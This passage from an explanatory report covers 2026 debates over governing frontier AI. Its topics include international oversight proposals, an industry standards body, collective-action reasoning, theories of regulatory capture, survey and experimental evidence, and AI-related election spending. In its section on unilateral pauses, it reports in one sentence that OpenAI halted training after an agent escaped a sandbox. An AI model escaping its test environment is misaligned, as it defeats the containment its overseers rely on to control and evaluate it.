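| Shared standards, September 2026 | Frontier developers in countries that adopt the standards | Capability benchmarks | National governments, if they choose | None |
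| Limits on superintelligence, November 2026 | All frontier labs | Perplexity, and whether people can still monitor the models | Unspecified | None |

Enforcement powers became weaker in the later proposals. The international authority proposed in 2023 could have stopped a company from deploying a system, but neither the September standards nor the November essay gave an international body that power. OpenAI had already moved towards voluntary cooperation in November 2025, when it recommended that frontier labs agree on shared safety principles.

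The aims became somewhat more ambitious. The 2023 essay listed a limit on yearly growth in frontier capability as one option for coordination among developers. The November essay made limits on capability the main proposal and tied each increase to evidence of safety, whereas a fixed annual rate would have let capability keep growing even if safeguards fell behind.

The missing deadlines matter more than they did in 2023 because Altman now expects superintelligence much sooner. He thinks data centres might hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028. The NPT took effect more than a decade after the IAEA began work, and a similar delay for AI would last well beyond that date.

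### Hassabis and the industry's own standards body

In a July essay, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different institution, a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. According to Huxiu, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and formal requirements for deployment might follow once the system had matured. Years earlier, Hassabis had suggested pooling research in an AI counterpart to CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. Under the 2026 proposal, companies would keep competing and the new body would test their models.

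Rubio-Licht (2026) explains in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the July essay prompted talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies first wanted federal oversight, but Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

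Other technology companies had opposed it. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against a standards body. The Chinese financial news report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) attributes the delay to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

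Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead with an AI safety group without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and work out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made.

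Its planners disagree about who should test the models. CAISI already does some of this work, but 李 reports that some members of the planning group doubt it has the resources for increasingly complex tests. They want additional tests, which the new authority could run or leave to independent evaluators. If the authority runs them, its founders will help pay for and run tests of their own products. Independent evaluators would need money and access to unreleased models, both of which the companies control. CAISI is more independent of the companies, but an administration that has shown little interest in new AI rules controls its budget.

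The authority would also decide which models need an evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round, though their models could qualify later. Critics worry that the founders could use the standards to keep out competitors, especially open-model developers. At first, however, the arrangement would burden the founders but not Meta.

The comparison with FINRA makes the authority sound stronger than it would be. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the business. Federal law requires most brokerage firms to join it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A company that disliked the AI authority's findings could apparently leave. The founders have not yet said what enforcement powers the authority would have. Bill Gates has argued that self-regulation is not enough for AI, according to Stan. One person involved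 with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions to answer public concern without solving the problem.

### Wanting a rule and refusing to go first

In October, Altman explained to OpenAI's staff why the company would not slow down on its own while it waited for an international agreement. The Information reported the meeting on 19 October, citing two people who knew what he had said, and Huxiu summarises the report. Altman described three ways to govern superintelligence:

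- An international body like the IAEA could inspect the most advanced developers and impose safety conditions.
- The leading labs could merge, or develop frontier models through one institution that shared them with participating countries. Altman called this the "Demis" plan, though it goes much further than what Hassabis proposed in July.
- One company could get so far ahead that it could stop all the others. Altman named this after Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who had used burning every GPU as an extreme illustration but did not recommend it.

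Altman preferred international regulation and thought the third option was terrible. He wanted OpenAI to choose a direction within a year. But he told staff that the company could not risk giving up its competitive position while waiting for others to coordinate.

This is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would benefit from a shared rule but each party loses by following it alone. Imagine two companies that can either race or slow down, with invented scores for how good each outcome is for them:

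| | Company B slows | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had slowed. A promise to slow down would not help, because each would still gain by breaking it. They need a penalty that makes racing less attractive.

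The situation changes if the companies think racing is dangerous even for the winner. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner might lose control of its own superintelligence. Then A does best by slowing if B slows, and by racing if B races. Each company mainly needs proof that the other has stopped racing, and penalties matter less. Altman's warnings about losing control suggest that he sees it this way. Zuckerberg and Huang seem less worried, and penalties would be necessary if even one important company had the first set of scores.

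Anthropic made a similar argument in June. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes the company's view that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had too. Anthropic thought the incentive to cheat was enormous because whoever continued in secret "could inherit the lead". Goldstein agreed, but noted that the company's report never mentioned China, and he thought a global pause was impossible without China.

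The collective-action problem is real, but it is a weaker excuse than it might seem. A company that would slow down if its rivals had to should be especially keen on enforcement, because only enforcement protects it from being overtaken. Yet OpenAI proposed international standards that no government would have to adopt. It went further in the United States, where by mid-September, according to Rubio-Licht, it was backing the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a dangerous model. OpenAI may think, plausibly, that governments will not give a foreign body such power, but then its international standards will solve the collective-action problem only if the most important governments all adopt them.

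Companies can also take limited steps alone. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. The November essay cites a pause in September, when OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped a sandbox, a closed test environment. On the day OpenAI published that essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

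The companies gave something up to take these steps, so the steps are better evidence of sincerity than a speech. But they are temporary, and a company that accepts a six-week delay may still refuse a two-year one, which would probably let a competitor overtake it. Altman's promise in New York and his warning to staff are therefore compatible, but OpenAI would probably not slow down alone if that meant losing its position in the race.

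### How governments responded

Several governments seemed willing to go further than voluntary standards. On 22 September, the day before Altman addressed the Security Council, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, Stan reports. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed common standards with world leaders at a G7 summit in France before Altman's July article, according to SiliconANGLE.

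International oversight would be hard to create. France convened the Security Council meeting where Altman spoke. The council can impose binding duties on countries, but the United States and China could each veto them. Altman wanted the US government to lead, but the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

Governments can do some of this without an international agreement. The EU's AI Act requires any developer that sells one of the largest models in the EU to evaluate it and report serious incidents, wherever the company trained it. The act does not cover models that companies train abroad and never offer in the EU, so an international agreement would still have to cover those.

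## Evidence on motive from surveys, experiments and political spending

Two groups of critics doubt the companies' reasons for wanting frontier-only regulation, but they disagree about whether it would lead to too little regulation or too much. The AI Now Institute, a research group, and its co-founder Meredith Whittaker argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention from the harm AI is already doing and so helps the companies escape regulation they need. The investor Marc Andreessen argues that frontier rules are unnecessary and would protect the leading companies from smaller rivals.

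Each charge would need different evidence. If Whittaker is right, warnings of catastrophe should make people or legislators care less about problems such as biased hiring software. If Andreessen is right, the leading companies should be willing to spend money to secure burdensome rules that their rivals would struggle to meet.

The charge that warnings of extinction distract from AI's current harms has respectable supporters. *Big bang, low bar* discusses an editorial in *Nature* that called on people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into causal steps and questions each one. For example, critics say the warnings have increased hype and investment, but ChatGPT could have caused the investment, which then caused the warnings. Even if the warnings did bring in money,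 that would not necessarily take attention away from current harms.

### Who gains from a rule

Andreessen's charge relies on George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries often want regulation because they can get rules that serve them. If a licence requires a safety department that costs $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.5 per cent of it on the department, while a company with $100 million would spend half of its revenue. If the licence keeps out a rival that would have cost the large company more than $50 million a year in profit, the large company gains. Its customers lose, but perhaps only a few dollars each, so few of them will write to Congress.

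Another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. Baptists in the American South wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the ban because legal shops had to close. Politicians could cite the Baptists' reasons for a rule that also helped the bootleggers, and the two groups never had to meet. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen described sincere AI safety campaigners as the Baptists and chief executives who ask for regulation as the bootleggers.

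Yandle's theory is more useful for predicting which version of a rule will pass than for judging whether the rule is good, since the Baptists may have been right about Sunday drinking. Bootleggers would support a ban on Sunday sales but not a police campaign against bootlegging. Similarly, we would expect AI companies to accept a duty to publish documents more readily than liability for a disaster, which is roughly what happened in California and New York.

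Frontier-only rules fit Stigler's model badly because they exempt small rivals. They could still hold back a laboratory that has just crossed the threshold, or an open-weight developer, which cannot control copies of its models. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes centralised regulation of AI, accepts that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. Large firms have more often made clever use of existing rules.

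Later theories of capture also cover rules that are too weak. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes quickly, a few companies have most of the resources, and those companies know far more than their regulators. Legislators who recognise their ignorance ask experts for help, and many of those experts have a stake in the answer.

### What technology founders thought in 2017

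An executive might oppose broad AI law out of conviction rather than self-interest. The best evidence on this predates the current debate. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019), Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra asked technology entrepreneurs what they wanted from government.

The researchers contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, in February 2017. About 16 per cent replied, and 603 remained after the researchers excluded those who were neither American citizens nor residents. Most were millionaires. For comparison, they surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

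The entrepreneurs were mostly Democrats, and they strongly supported redistribution. 83 per cent favoured higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year, and 82 per cent wanted universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes. But 82 per cent also thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 70 per cent opposed regulating Uber like a taxi company. The researchers then asked everyone to choose among four combinations of views:

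| | Technology entrepreneurs | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate tightly, redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| Don't regulate tightly, redistribute | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Regulate tightly, don't redistribute | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| Do neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

To test whether business interests explained the entrepreneurs' hostility to regulation, Broockman and colleagues asked a random half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise its prices when demand was high. The other half answered the same question about florists on a holiday. Among the entrepreneurs, 93 per cent thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96 per cent thought the florists' was, although few of them probably had a financial interest in florists. Most Democrats and Republicans in the general public thought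 the florists' pricing was unfair. The entrepreneurs were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating finance, health insurance and oil, by about the same margin as for technology.

In 2018 Broockman and colleagues gave the survey to Stanford undergraduates. Among computer science students, 57 per cent chose redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39 per cent of biology students. The difference seems to appear before people have companies to protect. The students may have been thinking of their future careers, but that would not easily explain why they wanted to tax the rich. The researchers accept that none of this proves what caused the entrepreneurs' views.

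The survey is limited evidence about AI companies because its typical respondent ran a much smaller company than OpenAI and it included no questions about catastrophic risk. But if most technology founders already disliked regulating florists, an AI executive who opposes rules on hiring software may sincerely believe that such rules do more harm than good, which makes a cynical explanation of that opposition less convincing. The survey also makes Altman's 2023 request for licences more surprising. He may have been unusually worried, or he may have expected the licences never to apply to OpenAI, and a survey of other people cannot show which.

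### Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with preregistered hypotheses, that tested the distraction charge on the public. The experiments took place in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

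Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which they rated as more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The third, larger experiment found a slight change in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance. Any distraction effect on the public is probably small, if it exists at all.

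Hoes and Gilardi measured what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines, but the distraction charge is mainly about legislators. A survey respondent can worry more about pathogens without worrying less about hiring, while a committee that spends June on a frontier bill cannot spend the same hours on a hiring bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. Hoes herself drew a modest conclusion, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of attention to present ones.

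Extinction would also be a strange subject for companies to choose if they wanted to distract the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. The result is not much help in judging the charge about legislators either, since a senator who has had a classified briefing may react differently.

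### What policy experts have seen

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They asked how AI companies influence American policy and what a captured policy would look like. They define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, so successful lobbying for a good law does not count as capture.

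Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed Andreessen's charge that companies use regulation to hold back competitors, and two of those doubted that it applied. One said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Wei and colleagues also question whether some companies' accusations of capture are sincere, and cite Andreessen and his firm among their examples.

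Agenda-setting was the most common method of influence, coming up in 15 of the 17 interviews, compared with 13 for direct lobbying. Some examples fit the displacement reading. An AI ethics researcher said that companies steer discussion towards the text and images their models produce, which leaves uses in policing, surveillance and the military with less scrutiny. Other interviewees worried that voluntary safety policies, including Anthropic's, would become the template for law. But interviewees also said that companies had pushed for rules on particular uses rather than on general-purpose models. That is the opposite of frontier-only regulation, so companies do not always steer the agenda towards catastrophic risk.

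A former congressional staffer offered a motive that fits some of the later bills well. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, because such a law costs it little and forces competitors to do the same. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 looks like an example. Such support is self-interested, but it harms the public only if the company's practices are poor or if the law stops anyone from demanding more.

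These interviews are limited evidence. The researchers chose people partly for convenience and did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the evidence on the companies' motives is second-hand. They also showed interviewees a list of methods of influence, which may have prompted some answers. The number of people who mentioned a method does not measure how well it works. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured at the time, though many worried about the industry's influence.

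*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a newer and broader study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, examined news articles about large international AI events. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, it found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, like those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape or harms the national interest. A company can make these ordinary arguments against regulation without a theory of superintelligence. But the study has a weakness similar to the earlier one's, because news articles can show only that a tactic was in use, not whether it changed a law.

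### Lobbying and campaign money

Spending is harder to fake than a speech, but it can be hard to interpret. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. In Brussels, 77 per cent of the registered meetings that senior Commission officials held about AI that year were with industry. These records show who lobbied but not what they asked for. Two companies could report lobbying on the same bill even if one supported it and the other opposed it.

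Campaign money is easier to interpret because it supports or opposes a named candidate. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI money in the 2026 elections came mainly from two networks. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes their aims and much of their funding. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, adds figures for Public First's donors.

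| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic ($20 million), undisclosed sources ($30 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million in support |

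Brockman is OpenAI's president, but the money was his and his wife's, not the company's. Other donors included the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity, according to NOTUS. The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by a critic who writes as nomadsvagabonds, pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI was asking for one federal standard without having said what it should contain, while its president was helping to fund a campaign against state rules. OpenAI did not publish a detailed federal plan until June 2026.

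Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act as a member of the New York State Assembly, and Leading the Future spent heavily to stop him from winning the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. If its donors had considered frontier rules a valuable barrier against competitors, they would have had good reason to leave him alone. They may have objected to state rules in particular, and Bores's original bill was much tougher than the one that became law. Still, this is some of the clearest evidence on the competition charge, and it goes against Andreessen's theory. The law also spared the small companies Andreessen says he wants to protect, which is awkward for him.

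The primary is equally hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public position. Bores lost on 23 June, the same month that OpenAI proposed binding federal duties much like those in the RAISE Act. OpenAI's president may spend his own money as he likes, and he and the company may disagree, but a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a frontier bill would probably notice the $8.1 million in spending before OpenAI's blueprint.

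Anthropic's donation to Public First matches its stated policy goals, though its leaked draft bill would have done less than its published framework. The donation is decent evidence that Anthropic wanted some binding rules, since doing nothing would have been a cheaper way to avoid them, but it doesn't show how strict Anthropic wanted them to be. Public First also has undisclosed donors, whose motives outsiders can't judge.

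### The charge of "regulatory nihilism"

Two months before that primary, OpenAI published a 13-page paper called "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". According to *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026), the paper offered ideas for an economy with superintelligence, including public wealth funds, tax changes and a shorter working week. Altman compared the ideas to the New Deal, President Roosevelt's 1930s programme.

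Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, objected that changes of this size would take enormous political effort to bring about. On that reading, he wrote, the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He meant that OpenAI could appear to have a plan while opposing regulation that legislators could pass. He wanted the industry to put its campaign money and lobbying skill behind ideas like the paper's.

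OpenAI had already answered part of this in the paper's introduction, which presented the ideas as a starting point for others to refine, challenge or choose among through the democratic process, not as final recommendations. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, thought the paper deserved to be taken seriously on those terms. She added that OpenAI should not also be the one to finish the conversation, because it had more at stake than anyone.

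Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had fought OpenAI over SB 53, judged the paper less harshly than Leicht did. He considered it a real improvement on earlier ones and liked its suggestions on audits, incident reporting and government restrictions on certain uses of AI. "Nihilism" is too strong a word for a paper that included some regulation, and OpenAI's support for the Illinois audits a month later also counts against that description. Leicht's complaint about money is better supported, because Leading the Future was still attacking Bores, as Calvin pointed out at the time.

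The paper's main ideas closely resemble the combination that 60 per cent of entrepreneurs chose in 2017, in which the government taxes the rich and leaves business fairly free. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI's leaders believe in the ideas, but it does not make the ideas an adequate substitute for regulation. A job applicant rejected by software could receive a share of AI profits from a public wealth fund and still not learn why she was rejected.

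### The 2026 elections

In March 2026, all three Republicans that Leading the Future backed in House primaries in Texas and North Carolina won, all in safe Republican seats, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). In New York, the group opposed Bores, who lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores later said that the spending had helped draw attention to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

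Fortune (2026) reported that by late June, groups that wanted more safety regulation had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million by groups on the industry's side, which favoured faster development. Leading the Future then became cautious. Bot Mutiny, summarising an analysis by The Intercept, reports that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

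The competitive race in November on which the network spent the most was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races also lost, according to a Fortune count that Stan cites. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side with AI or cryptocurrency money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called, though the cryptocurrency industry accounted for most of the $250 million.

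These losses are weak evidence that voters rejected the industry's position on frontier rules. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so many Republicans would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Many voters were also angry about a more local issue, AI data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day.

The results are also weak evidence of what the donors wanted, but they may change what the donors do. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million. Its choice of candidates to support or attack while Congress considers a new frontier bill will be worth watching. The money may become harder to trace. The network had already sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog group has alleged that this broke federal disclosure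 rules.
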